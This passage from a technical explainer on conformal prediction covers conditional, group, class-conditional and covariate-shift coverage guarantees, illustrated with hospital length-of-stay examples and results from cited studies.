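where β describes how smooth the distribution of the answers is. With β = 1, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 16 times as much data for one input and about 8,000 times as much for ten. Lei and Wasserman themselves say that their method is unsuitable for high-dimensional problems. A much stronger assumption, such as a linear model with normal errors, allows useful conditional guarantees without very large samples.

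The user can also require coverage only for chosen subgroups, rather than for every subgroup. Barber and colleagues show that this works if the family of subgroups is simple enough for the amount of data. They measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. For groups of patients within some distance of a chosen record, the VC dimension is one more than the number of measurements in the record. If the dimension is 2n + 2 or more, the lower bound of Theorem 2 applies again, under a slightly stronger version of the requirement. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes such restricted targets as a partial way around the impossibility of conditional coverage.

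### Medians and individual risks

A doctor might only want to know the typical stay for such a patient, such as the median among all patients with the same record. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (Medarametla and Candès, 2021) shows that, without assumptions about the distribution, estimating this conditional median is hardly easier than predicting the patient's own stay, even though averages can usually be estimated more precisely than individual outcomes can be predicted.

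The problem is worse for the mean. Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no useful distribution-free confidence interval exists even for the mean of a whole population, because a value too rare to appear in the data can still be large enough to change the mean by any amount.

The median is less sensitive to rare values, and a split conformal interval with 95% coverage also contains the conditional median with probability at least 90%, averaged over patients. An interval that misses the median lies entirely on one side of it, so it misses the answer at least half the time. If more than 10% of the intervals missed the median, more than 5% would miss the answer, which would contradict the 95% coverage.

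However, more data can't make such intervals arbitrarily short. If inputs do not recur, any method that guarantees to cover the conditional median with 90% probability must also cover the patient's own stay with 90% probability, so its intervals must be as wide as prediction intervals. The argument uses another imaginary register, in which each record belongs to one patient, whose own stay is therefore the median for that record. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) attributes the difficulty of such inference to the bias of the estimated regression function, which is hard to measure.

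Medarametla and Candès tested four conformal scores on simulated data, with 5,000 examples and a coverage target of 90%. For two of the three distributions, the intervals contained the median more than 99% of the time. In the third, the outcome was zero almost half the time and otherwise close to 1 or −1, depending on the input, so the median was hard to identify from the data. Average coverage was about 90%, but it was at most 20% at the worst inputs. A regression forest without conformal calibration achieved only 84% on average.

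A similar limit applies to individual risks. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, the conditional mean is the patient's probability of "yes". Barber showed in 2020 that if inputs do not recur, intervals guaranteed to contain this probability 90% of the time must also contain the outcome itself 90% of the time. Suppose that every patient has a 30% risk of readmission. Intervals that contain 0 but not 1 would contain the outcome for only 70% of patients. To reach 90%, at least two thirds of the intervals would have to contain both values, and so run from 0% to 100%. A classifier's estimate that a patient has a 92% probability of pneumonia therefore cannot get a useful distribution-free guarantee if all records are different. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) treats discrete inputs as the opposite extreme and studies the cases in between.

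### Limiting the variation in miss rates

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, regard the miss rate as a function of the input, m(x), and limit the size of this function as a whole. They measure its size by the L^k norm:

(E[m(X)^k])^(1/k) ≤ α

When k = 1, a bound on the Lᵏ norm of the miss rate is marginal coverage. As k increases, high miss rates count for more, and in the limit the bound applies to the highest miss rate at any input, which is conditional coverage. Prediction sets that are always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10% have 90% marginal coverage, but the L² norm of their miss rate is √0.1, or about 32%. Lowering that norm to 10%, with still no misses in the larger group, would require a miss rate of at most about 32% in the smaller group.

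With only one answer for each input, even the k = 2 guarantee is generally impossible for m(x) itself. Lee and Ren therefore use a local miss rate, which averages over inputs near a chosen centre and gives closer ones more weight. Their method for k = 2 divides the calibration patients into pairs and draws a random centre for each pair. For a given threshold, it checks whether the prediction sets would miss both patients. If two independent patients have the same miss rate, the probability of missing both is that rate squared, so the weighted share of double misses estimates the average squared local miss rate. The method then chooses the lowest threshold at which this estimate, after a small correction, is no more than α². This guarantees L² coverage for every distribution and sample size, provided that the weights are scaled by an estimate from the training data.

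The guarantee also limits how many neighbourhoods can have a high miss rate. With α = 0.1 and k = 2, the local miss rate is 20% or more around at most (0.1/0.2)² = 25% of centres. The limit is 50% under marginal coverage and 12.5% with k = 3. A patient can still have a much higher miss rate than their neighbourhood as a whole.

In one of Lee and Ren's simulations, the input is uniform between 0 and 10, and the standard deviation of the answer is 1 when the input is at most 8, and 5 when it is larger. The target miss rate is 20%. With the absolute residual as the score, split conformal prediction missed far too often at some inputs, probably those above 8. The L² method reduced these miss rates by widening all the intervals.

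A simplified calculation shows how far this can help. It assumes that the model predicts the mean exactly and applies the L² condition directly to m(x). Split conformal intervals then have a half-width of 1.81 and miss 7% of answers for inputs up to 8 and 72% for inputs above 8. The L² condition raises the half-width to 3.80, which nearly eliminates misses for inputs up to 8 but still misses 45% of answers above that point. A score that adjusts for the standard deviation works much better. Its half-widths are 1.28 for inputs up to 8 and 6.41 above 8, with 80% coverage in both regions. When Lee and Ren used a score based on estimated quantiles, which can adapt in this way, split conformal prediction and the L² method produced similar sets. They recommend k = 2 for most problems because larger values need far more data to give intervals of a practical width.

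## Guarantees for groups, classes and similar inputs

A hospital can guarantee coverage for each patient group it specifies. It sorts its calibration patients by group, runs split conformal prediction separately in each group and compares a new patient's scores with the threshold for that patient's group. With 400 calibration patients under 65 and 600 older ones, the rank argument holds within each group, so coverage is at least 90% in both. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction, after Piet Mondrian's paintings of separate rectangles, and it requires groups that do not overlap.

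### A threshold for each class

The groups can also be the answers themselves. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, imagine a system that lists possible diagnoses from a CT scan of the head. Its lists contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time, but they only ever include common and fairly harmless conditions such as concussion, and never a bleed inside the skull, which can be fatal. A doctor would want class-conditional coverage:

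P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every class y

To guarantee coverage for each diagnosis, the user computes a separate threshold for each one from the calibration patients who had it. Suppose a single threshold keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. If the classifier tends to give pulmonary embolism a low probability even in patients who have it, the threshold for embolism alone might be 5%. A patient with probabilities of 90% for pneumonia and 8% for embolism would get only pneumonia on the list under the single threshold, but both diagnoses under separate thresholds.

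Coverage can differ greatly between classes. Ding and colleagues ran standard conformal prediction on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a coverage target of 90%. Marginal coverage was 89.8%, but the prediction sets contained "flamingo" for 99.2% of the flamingos and "water jug" for only 50.8% of the water jugs. For such images, Ding and colleagues consider class-conditional coverage a more natural target than coverage at each input. A photograph of a dog has one correct label, so the label is no longer random once the photograph is known.

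Separate thresholds need enough calibration cases in every class. If 0.5% of patients have a pulmonary embolism, 1,000 calibration patients include about five of them. At α = 0.1 a threshold requires at least nine, so the method includes embolism in every patient's prediction set. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) points out that this can make the sets uninformative. A hospital would need about 200,000 patients to get 1,000 calibration cases of embolism.

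Classes that just pass the minimum number of calibration cases can still have coverage well below the average. With ten calibration cases, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, and coverage follows a Beta(10, 1) distribution. The average is 91%, but the probability that coverage is below 80% is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In a classifier with 1,000 classes and ten calibration cases for each, about 107 classes would have coverage below 80%, even though the guarantee holds for every class on average over calibration sets.

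Ding and colleagues therefore pool classes with similar score distributions. They use part of the calibration data to compute several quantiles of each class's scores, from the median up to the 90th percentile, and group classes with similar quantiles using a standard clustering algorithm. They then use the remaining calibration data to compute one threshold per cluster. Classes too rare to be placed in a cluster get the threshold that standard conformal prediction would use.

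Clustering the classes guarantees coverage within each cluster, but it guarantees coverage within each class only if all classes in a cluster have the same score distribution. If their cumulative distributions differ by at most 3 percentage points at every score, no class's coverage can be more than 3 points below its cluster's. In experiments on four image data sets with 100 to 1,000 classes, clustering typically did better on class coverage and set size than either a single threshold for all classes or a separate threshold for each class.

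Many datasets have a few common classes and a very large number of rare ones. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) applied separate thresholds to PlantNet-300K, a dataset of plant photographs. The thresholds reduced the number of classes with too little coverage, but did not bring it to zero. Some of the remaining violations may be due to noise in the test. A class with ten test images and a true coverage of exactly 90% has a 7% chance of a measured coverage of 70% or lower.

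Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, say that existing methods give either small sets with poor class coverage or extremely large sets with very good class coverage. They propose two compromises and demonstrate them on the same plant collection, with 1,081 classes, and on iNaturalist-2018, with 8,142. The first sets each class's threshold between its class-specific value and the common one. The second adjusts the score for how common each class is, to raise macro-coverage, the average of the coverage in each class. Both guarantee only marginal coverage. Macro-coverage gives a rare plant as much weight as a common one, but because it is an average, it could be 90% across 1,081 classes even if the sets never contained the right answer for 108 of them.

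### Subgroups that overlap

A 70-year-old woman who smokes belongs to at least three groups for which a hospital might want a coverage guarantee. Mondrian conformal prediction would need a separate cell for every combination of sex, age and smoking, and the cells soon become too small. Barber and colleagues propose a method that avoids this division by allowing subgroups to overlap. The user chooses the subgroups, and the method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in each one that makes up at least a share δ of the population.

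The method computes a threshold for every subgroup in the family that has enough calibration patients. A new patient gets the highest threshold among the subgroups they belong to. If the threshold is 3.8 days for all patients, 3.5 for women and 5.2 for people over 65, a 70-year-old woman gets an interval of plus or minus 5.2 days, and a 40-year-old woman gets plus or minus 3.8 days.

Their Theorem 3 proves the guarantee. In any subgroup in the family with a share of at least δ, each member gets a threshold at least as high as the subgroup's own, so a miss requires a score above the subgroup's threshold, and the rank argument limits how often that happens. This reasoning fails only if the subgroup is left out because it has too few calibration patients by chance. With 1,000 calibration patients and δ = 0.1, the method leaves out subgroups with fewer than 63. It wrongly leaves out a particular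 large subgroup with probability at most 1/1,000, and compensates by using a slightly stricter error rate within each subgroup. For a subgroup with 100 calibration patients, the threshold becomes the 92nd smallest score instead of the 91st.

Theorem 3 holds for any family, but the intervals can be very wide if the family has a large VC dimension, which is the largest number of points it can divide in every possible way. The family of groups of the form "patients younger than some age" has VC dimension 1. It cannot divide two patients in every way, because no such group includes a 60-year-old and excludes a 30-year-old. Age bands with both a lower and an upper limit have dimension 2, because they can pick out any selection from two patients of different ages, but no band includes the youngest and oldest of three without the one in between. For groups that consist of everyone whose weighted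 sum of d measurements exceeds some cut-off, as in many medical risk scores, the dimension is d + 1.

Theorem 4 shows that for families of subgroups with a VC dimension of at least 2n + 2, the method can do no better than lowering the error rate for everyone. The threshold comes from a smaller version of the imaginary register in the impossibility proof, with n + 1 surprising patients and n + 1 ordinary ones. This register is enough if some subgroup in the family contains all the surprising patients and none of the ordinary ones. Under a slightly stricter definition of VC dimension, which applies to almost all sets of points, a family of that dimension has such a subgroup for practically every register.

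Theorem 5 covers simple families, whose VC dimension is at most a constant times δn/(log n)². With high probability, the intervals are almost the same as those the method would produce if it knew the true distribution. The paper does not give the constant. Without it, the limit at δ = 0.1 is about 2 for 1,000 calibration patients and about 75 for 100,000. Age bands might be feasible with the smaller data set, but a family built from dozens of measurements would need a data set closer in size to the larger one.

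Even with perfect knowledge of the distribution, the method's intervals may not be short, because each patient gets the highest threshold of any subgroup they belong to. The intervals approach the shortest possible ones if the model's predictions approach the true averages and the errors have the same symmetric distribution for every patient, with small errors more likely than large ones. Under those conditions, however, the intervals from ordinary split conformal prediction do too. Barber and colleagues leave open how to find the highest threshold efficiently when the family has very many subgroups.

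### Weighting functions instead of groups

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, criticise that method as sometimes impossible to compute and far too cautious. They start from another way of writing conditional coverage. Exact conditional coverage holds if and only if

E[f(X)(1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f of the input, where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The inner bracket is 0.1 for a correct set and −0.9 for a miss when α = 0.1, so over many patients it averages zero if a tenth of the sets miss. The function f determines how much each patient counts in this average.

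Since nobody can satisfy the equation for every f, the user picks a family of functions and requires it only for those. If the family contains only constants, the result is marginal coverage. If f is 1 for patients in a group G and 0 for everyone else, the left side becomes

P(X ∈ G) × [P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) − (1 − α)].

This is zero only if coverage in the group is exactly 1 − α. The user can include one such function for each group, and the groups may overlap. The functions can also vary gradually. If f is the patient's age, an 80-year-old counts twice as much as a 40-year-old, and the requirement is 1 − α coverage in a population with proportionally more old people.

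The threshold now has to vary with the input, and the method fits it by quantile regression. Ordinary regression estimates an average, while quantile regression estimates a value that a chosen share of outcomes do not exceed. It does so by penalising errors unequally. For a score S and a threshold θ, the penalty is

(1 − α)(S − θ) if S ≥ θ, and α(θ − S) if S < θ.

With α = 0.1, a score one unit above the threshold is penalized nine times as heavily as a score one unit below it. The total penalty is therefore smallest when nine scores lie below the threshold for each one above. Fitting a single constant this way gives the usual split conformal threshold, as long as the fit includes the new patient's score. Gibbs and colleagues replace the constant with a function g from the chosen family. For groups, g(x) is the sum of one coefficient for each group the patient belongs to.

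The new patient's score is unknown, so the method tries candidate answers, much as full conformal prediction does, but without retraining the model. For each answer y, it fits g to the n calibration scores and the score y would have, and keeps y if that score does not exceed g at the new patient's record. Raising the trial score can only move an answer from inside the set to outside, so the method can search for the cut-off instead of repeating the whole fit for every y.

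The proof uses the fact that at the minimum of the total penalty, a small change to g in the direction of any f in the family makes no difference. If no score lies exactly on the fitted threshold, this means that

f(X₁)(1{S₁ ≤ g(X₁)} − (1 − α)) + … + f(Xₙ₊₁)(1{Sₙ₊₁ ≤ g(Xₙ₊₁)} − (1 − α)) = 0.

The new patient is exchangeable with the others and the fit treats all of them alike, so each term has the same expected value. The terms sum to zero, so the new patient's term has expected value zero, which is the required equation.

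In practice, some scores lie exactly on the threshold, roughly as many as the function has coefficients. The method counts them as covered, so coverage in each group is at least 1 − α but can be higher. For continuous scores, the excess is at most the number of groups divided by (n + 1) × P(X ∈ G). With 20 groups, the bound for a group that makes up 5% of the population is 40 percentage points with 1,000 calibration patients, which is too large to be informative, and 4 points with 10,000. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 1 − α coverage in each group.

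Including the new patient matters most when the family is large relative to the data. Jung and colleagues proposed quantile regression on the calibration scores alone, which is simpler and has a guarantee for the particular calibration set. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the coverage of Jung's method was noticeably too low when there was one coefficient for every 10 to 20 calibration examples, while their own method stayed close to the target.

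A larger family also makes the sets larger. Gibbs and colleagues simulated inputs that have no relation to the answer and allowed the threshold to depend on more and more of them. The ideal interval was the same for every input, but each addition increased both the average interval length and the largest deviation from the coverage target under any single weighting. With at least n + 1 coefficients, the threshold function can pass through every score, and the prediction set contains every possible answer. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which proposes a competing method, describes the sets produced by Gibbs and colleagues' software as "significantly larger than optimal", but attributes this partly to their stronger guarantee.

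For an unlimited family, such as all weightings that favour inputs similar to some chosen one, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty that keeps g smooth. Coverage is then no longer exact, but the fitted function gives an estimate of the error for each weighting. They tested this on data about violent crime in American communities, with 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. They required exact coverage for weightings by the share of each of four racial groups and smoothness for the rest. The method met the 90% target under all four racial-group weightings, while split conformal prediction met it only overall. The method also correctly predicted where its own coverage would be off, with too many misses in communities with older populations and too few in those with high incomes. However, the neighbourhoods in this check were large, each equivalent to about 275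 of the 694 test communities.

Their other experiment was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments cells had received from microscope images. Image quality differs between laboratory runs, but new images aren't labeled by run. They therefore trained a model to predict the run and used its probabilities as the weighting functions. Split conformal coverage varied widely across the 14 runs and four cell types in the test, while the new method's coverage was close to 90% in all of them. The guarantee applies to the predicted probabilities, so the coverage for the actual runs is an empirical result.

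### Scores that adapt without a conditional guarantee

Many methods keep a single threshold but change the score so that hard cases get larger sets. The simplest version for numerical answers divides the absolute residual by an estimate of the likely size of the error for that input. With a threshold of 2, a patient with an expected error of one day gets an interval of plus or minus two days, and a patient with an expected error of four days gets plus or minus eight.

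Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a model to estimate a low and a high quantile of the answer for each input, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The method then uses calibration data to shift the two estimates. For example, the model might give one patient a range of 2 to 9 days and another a range of 4 to 20. If calibration lowers the bottom of each range by half a day and raises the top by one day, the final intervals are 1.5 to 10 days and 3.5 to 21 days. The shift is the same for both patients, so it cannot correct a model whose ranges are too narrow for one kind of patient and too wide for another.

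Adaptive prediction sets do something similar for classifiers. In the version that Gibbs and colleagues use, an answer's score is the total probability that the classifier assigns to all more likely answers. For a patient whose possible diagnoses have probabilities of 85%, 8%, 4% and 3%, the scores are 0, 0.85, 0.93 and 0.97, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps two diagnoses. For a patient with probabilities of 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%, the scores are 0, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85, so the same threshold keeps all four. The patient with the less certain diagnosis gets the longer list. If the score were one minus the probability, that patient could get an empty list.

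If the estimates behind such a score are accurate, coverage will be similar for all inputs. With unlimited data and the right kind of model, coverage can reach the target for every input. But for a finite sample, the only guarantee is marginal coverage. The same is true of localised conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input.

On the crime data, Gibbs and colleagues found that the coverage of conformalized quantile regression deviated from the target under some weightings, though not by much when the quantile model was linear. Localised conformal prediction also missed the target in neighbourhoods where its theory might lead a user to expect exact coverage. Gibbs and colleagues' method accepts any score, so a user can have both an adaptive score and a conditional guarantee. When they combined it with quantile regression, the intervals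 were about as long as before.

### Guarantees for a whole patient in radiotherapy

In radiotherapy planning, a dose-prediction model outputs a three-dimensional map of the radiation dose, divided into a very large number of small cubes called voxels. In *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) wanted an interval for every voxel. Voxels from one patient are not exchangeable with voxels from another, so calibrating on all of them together would give no guarantee. Patients can be exchangeable, so they reduce each patient to one score.

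One choice is the largest error across the patient's voxels. With 90% probability, the intervals then contain the true dose in every voxel of a new patient. The other is the 90th percentile of the patient's voxel errors. With 90% probability, the intervals then contain the true dose in at least 90% of the new patient's voxels.

Brodeur and colleagues tested both on a public data set of 340 patients with head and neck cancer. They used 240 patients to develop the prediction model and repeatedly split the other 100 evenly between calibration and testing. Average coverage was between 89% and 91% in all versions, but the interval widths varied greatly. The model's average error was 2.5 gray (the unit of radiation dose), and all intervals were limited to between 0 and 80 gray.

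| Score for each patient | Thresholds | Organs at risk | Tumour target | Rest of body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest voxel error | One for the whole body | 56.1 | 45.5 | 43.9 |
| Largest voxel error | One per region | 36.5 | 24.8 | 43.9 |
| 90th percentile of voxel errors | One for the whole body | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| 90th percentile of voxel errors | One per region | 15.4 | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| 90th percentile, scaled by estimated uncertainty | One per region | 14.6 | 8.1 | 12.6 |

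*Typical interval width in gray: the median over a patient's voxels, averaged over test patients and random divisions of the data.*

With the largest error as the score, a single badly predicted voxel widens the intervals everywhere, and nearly 100% of voxels were covered. Scaling this score by uncertainty made the intervals even wider with one threshold for the whole body, because a voxel with a large error and a small estimated uncertainty can produce an extreme score. Typical intervals in the organs at risk then spanned all 80 gray.

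Under the percentile score, a common threshold had covered 99% of voxels in the tumour target. Separate thresholds for each region halved the interval width there and slightly increased it in the rest of the body. They also prevent good coverage elsewhere from making up for misses in a vital organ. But each regional guarantee allows 10% of patients to fall short, and these may be different patients for each region, so the probability that all three regions meet their targets in the same patient is only guaranteed to be at least 70%.

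All of these guarantees are averages over patients, so they do not ensure 90% coverage for a patient with an unusual tumour, even though each guarantee concerns a whole patient. Brodeur and colleagues also doubt that voxel coverage is the right target. A planner may be able to spare either the left or the right parotid (salivary) gland by giving the other a high dose. The intervals have to allow for both plans, so they also allow a plan that gives both glands a high dose, which no doctor would accept.

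### How to measure conditional coverage

Coverage at an input cannot be measured if that input occurs only once, because its single prediction set either contains the true value or misses it. The usual check is to count misses within groups of test cases. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest grouping cases by features of the input or by the size of the set, and reporting the group with the lowest coverage.

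The lowest coverage figure can be misleading if there are many groups. If true coverage is exactly 90% in each of 100 groups, and each group has 50 test patients, there is about a 92% chance that at least one group will show coverage of 80% or less. Larger groups reduce this noise but can hide differences within them.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, treat checking conditional coverage as a prediction problem. They label each test case by whether its set contained the true answer and train a classifier to predict this label from the input. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting 90%. If one does, coverage must vary with the input or differ from 90% throughout.

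The size of the improvement measures the violation. With squared error as the loss, the best possible classifier improves on the constant prediction by the average squared difference between the coverage at each input and the target. If the target is 90% and coverage is 95% for nine tenths of patients and 45% for the rest, this is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical deviation of 15 percentage points. A real classifier improves by at most this much on average when tested on cases it was not trained on. The estimate is therefore conservative, and a result of zero may only mean that the classifier was too weak or had too little data. The method of Braun and colleagues can also separate coverage that is too low from coverage that is too high.

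A diagnostic can reveal a group with low coverage, but to protect that group the hospital would have to add it to its family of groups and calibrate again. Ideally it would calibrate on new patients, because a group chosen for its misses in the old data no longer satisfies the assumptions of the proof. Gibbs and colleagues think a few small adjustments on the same data are probably harmless.

Guaranteeing coverage for several groups does not guarantee it for their intersections either. Suppose that women over 65, women under 65, men over 65 and men under 65 each make up a quarter of patients. Coverage could be 80% for older women and younger men, and 100% for younger women and older men. It would then be exactly 90% for women, men, older patients and younger patients, so a hospital that had promised 90% coverage only for these four groups would meet every guarantee. The hospital could add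 guarantees for the intersections, but each intersection would have its own subgroups, and the impossibility results rule out useful guarantees for all of them.

Some groups cannot be added because the record doesn't identify them. If the hospital never asks about smoking, and nothing else in the record reveals it, smokers cannot have their own threshold, and no diagnostic can measure how often the prediction sets miss for them. Even perfect conditional coverage would hold only on average over smokers and non-smokers with identical records.

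## When the data in use differ from the calibration data

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict patients' length of stay, and calibrates the error threshold in summer for use in winter. The model's error is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 days for routine patients, and anything from 0 to 10 days for complex patients. In summer, 80% of patients are routine and 20% are complex. With a large calibration set, the threshold for 90% coverage is then 5 days, which covers all routine patients and half of the complex ones (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%). In winter, half of the patients are complex, so coverage falls to 75% (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50%), even though the model is as accurate as before for each kind of patient.

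A threshold of 8 days would bring coverage back to 90%. The hospital could find this threshold by calibrating on winter patients. At the start of winter, though, few of them have gone home, so the hospital has their records but doesn't yet know how long most of them will stay.

This is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes while the distribution of answers for each input stays the same. Separate thresholds of 3.6 days for routine patients and 9 days for complex ones would have prevented the loss, because 90% coverage in each group gives 90% in any mixture of the two. But this protects only against changes in the proportions of groups the hospital chose in advance. Protecting against every covariate shift would require conditional coverage, which no method can guarantee in a useful form.

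### Weighting the calibration scores

If the hospital knows how the mix of patients has changed, it can correct the threshold without any winter outcomes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration score a weight, the ratio of the new input density to the old:

w(x) = density of x among the new inputs / density of x among the calibration inputs

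The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a routine patient and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a complex one. For a new patient with record x, calibration patient i then has a share of

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The threshold is a weighted quantile, the smallest calibration score for which the scores at or below it have at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new patient's weight, but the method treats that patient's unknown score as infinite. If all weights are equal, this gives the ordinary split conformal threshold.

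Suppose the calibration set consists of 80 routine patients, all with errors below 4 days, and 20 complex patients with errors of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 10 days. Without weights, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, 5.5 days. With weights, each group has a total weight of 50, so each complex patient has a weight of 2.5. A new complex patient brings the total to 102.5, and the scores up to the threshold must make up at least 90% of that, or 92.25. The routine patients contribute 50, and it takes 17 complex patients to supply the other 42.25, so the threshold is 8.5 days. The threshold is the same for a new routine patient.

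The proof adapts the rank argument. Someone who has the records and lengths of stay of all 101 patients, but doesn't know which of them is the winter patient, would give each a probability of 1/101 if there were no shift. With the shift, the probability is proportional to the weight, so each complex patient, with a weight of 2.5, is four times as likely to be the winter patient as each routine one, with a weight of 0.625. The relation between record and length of stay cancels because it is the same in both seasons, which is why the method works only for covariate shift. The weighted threshold therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or above the winter patient's score. This guarantee is again marginal. A threshold of 8 days gives 90% coverage in winter overall, but only 80% for complex patients.

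Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from airfoils (sections of aircraft wings). They randomly split the data 5,000 times, each time using a quarter to fit a linear regression, a quarter for calibration and half for testing. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data to favour low values of one input and high values of another.

| Test data | Weights | Average coverage (target 90%) |
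|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Ratio estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Ratio estimated by random forests | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from one division of the data to another when the method used weights, because a weighted threshold depends mostly on the examples with large weights. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For the hospital's 100 patients, this is 100²/156.25 = 64. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with a calibration set of the effective size, its coverage varied about as much as the weighted method's.

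### Estimated and extreme weights

The hospital usually has to estimate the ratio, which it can do by training a classifier to distinguish new records from calibration records. With 100 records of each kind, 50 of the 70 complex patients are new, so the odds that a complex patient is new are 50 to 20, or 2.5, which is the correct weight. This requires only unlabelled records. The airfoil experiment was an easy test of this approach because it had only five inputs and a shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Random forests sometimes gave an input a probability of exactly 1 of being new, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Some of the resulting intervals were still much longer than those with logistic regression.

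An error in the ratio leads to an error in coverage. If the hospital thinks that 35% of its winter patients are complex when the true share is 50%, its threshold is about 7.1 days and coverage is about 86%. Here the hospital has to estimate only one proportion. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) studies shifts of this kind, where only the proportions of a finite number of groups change, and proves much stronger guarantees than those for estimated ratios in general. With many measurements and no such groups, the hospital would have to estimate the ratio as a function of all the measurements.

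Using an estimated ratio can also work better than using the true one. Suppose that 25 of the 100 calibration patients happen to be complex, instead of the expected 20. The true weights then give complex patients 57% of the total weight, although they make up only half of the winter patients. Weights estimated from the calibration patients bring the share back to 50%. Pournaderi (2026) shows in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* that this correction can make coverage vary less between large calibration sets than it does with the true weights. The result applies to ratios that follow a model with a fixed number of parameters, and it assumes that the model is correct.

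Very large ratios do little harm if they are rare enough. Pournaderi shows that the variation in coverage shrinks at the usual rate, as one over the square root of the number of calibration examples, exactly when the average squared ratio is finite, however large the largest ratio is. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere. Older bounds depend on the largest ratio, so they are no better than if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. But since the ratio averages 1 over the calibration distribution, the region contains only about 0.05% of the calibration inputs and 1% of the new ones. The average squared ratio is about 1.2, so the effective sample size falls by only about a sixth.

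If the average squared ratio is infinite, adding data reduces the variation more slowly. In one class of such shifts, the variation shrinks like 1/n^(1 − 1/p), where p is between 1 and 2 and is lower if extreme ratios are more common. With p = 1.5, halving the variation takes eight times as much data, compared with four times when the average squared ratio is finite.

The method cannot help with inputs that never occur in the calibration distribution. If 5% of winter patients have a disease that did not exist in summer, their ratio is infinite, and the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues excludes this case. For these patients, only an interval containing every possible length of stay is guaranteed to be correct. If the hospital gives them ordinary intervals, all of those intervals might be wrong. Overall coverage would then be 85.5%, assuming 90% coverage for everyone else.

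Patients who were merely very rare in summer can also get an infinite interval. At α = 0.1, this happens whenever the new patient's weight is more than a ninth of the calibration set's total weight. With 100 calibration patients, the total is about 100, so a weight above 11 is enough. Capping the weights keeps the intervals finite, but the guarantee then applies to a hypothetical population with fewer of these patients than the real one.

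### A bound on the loss of coverage

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives a limit on the loss of coverage that applies even if the hospital doesn't know the ratio or the shift is not a covariate shift. The limit uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For summer and winter patients it is 0.3, because 20% of summer patients and 50% of winter patients are complex, and no other event differs more in probability.

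The user chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example without looking at the data, and the new case has a weight of 1. The threshold is again a weighted quantile. If the examples are independent, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of example i and that of the new case. For dependent data, one replaces 2dᵢ with the distance between the distribution of the whole sequence and its distribution after example i and the new case have swapped places. If the data are exchangeable, swapping makes no difference and nothing is lost, whatever the weights. The weighted method for covariate shift lacks this protection, since a wrong estimate of the ratio can reduce coverage even if there has been no shift.

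Setting all weights to 1 gives a bound for ordinary split conformal prediction. For the hospital's winter patients, a slightly sharper version of this bound allows coverage to fall by 51 percentage points, so it guarantees only 39%, although actual coverage is 75%. The guarantee rises to about 57% if we use the distance between the distributions of the scores, which is 0.18, instead of the distance between the distributions of the patients.

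The hospital could rarely calculate either figure. The distances depend on the joint distribution of records and lengths of stay, and the hospital has no lengths of stay for the new patients. Even if it had some, it couldn't estimate the distance between two distributions of detailed records without further assumptions. If every record is different, two samples with no records in common could come from the same distribution or from two that don't overlap. The scores are easier to compare because each is a single number, but calculating them for the new patients also requires their lengths of stay.

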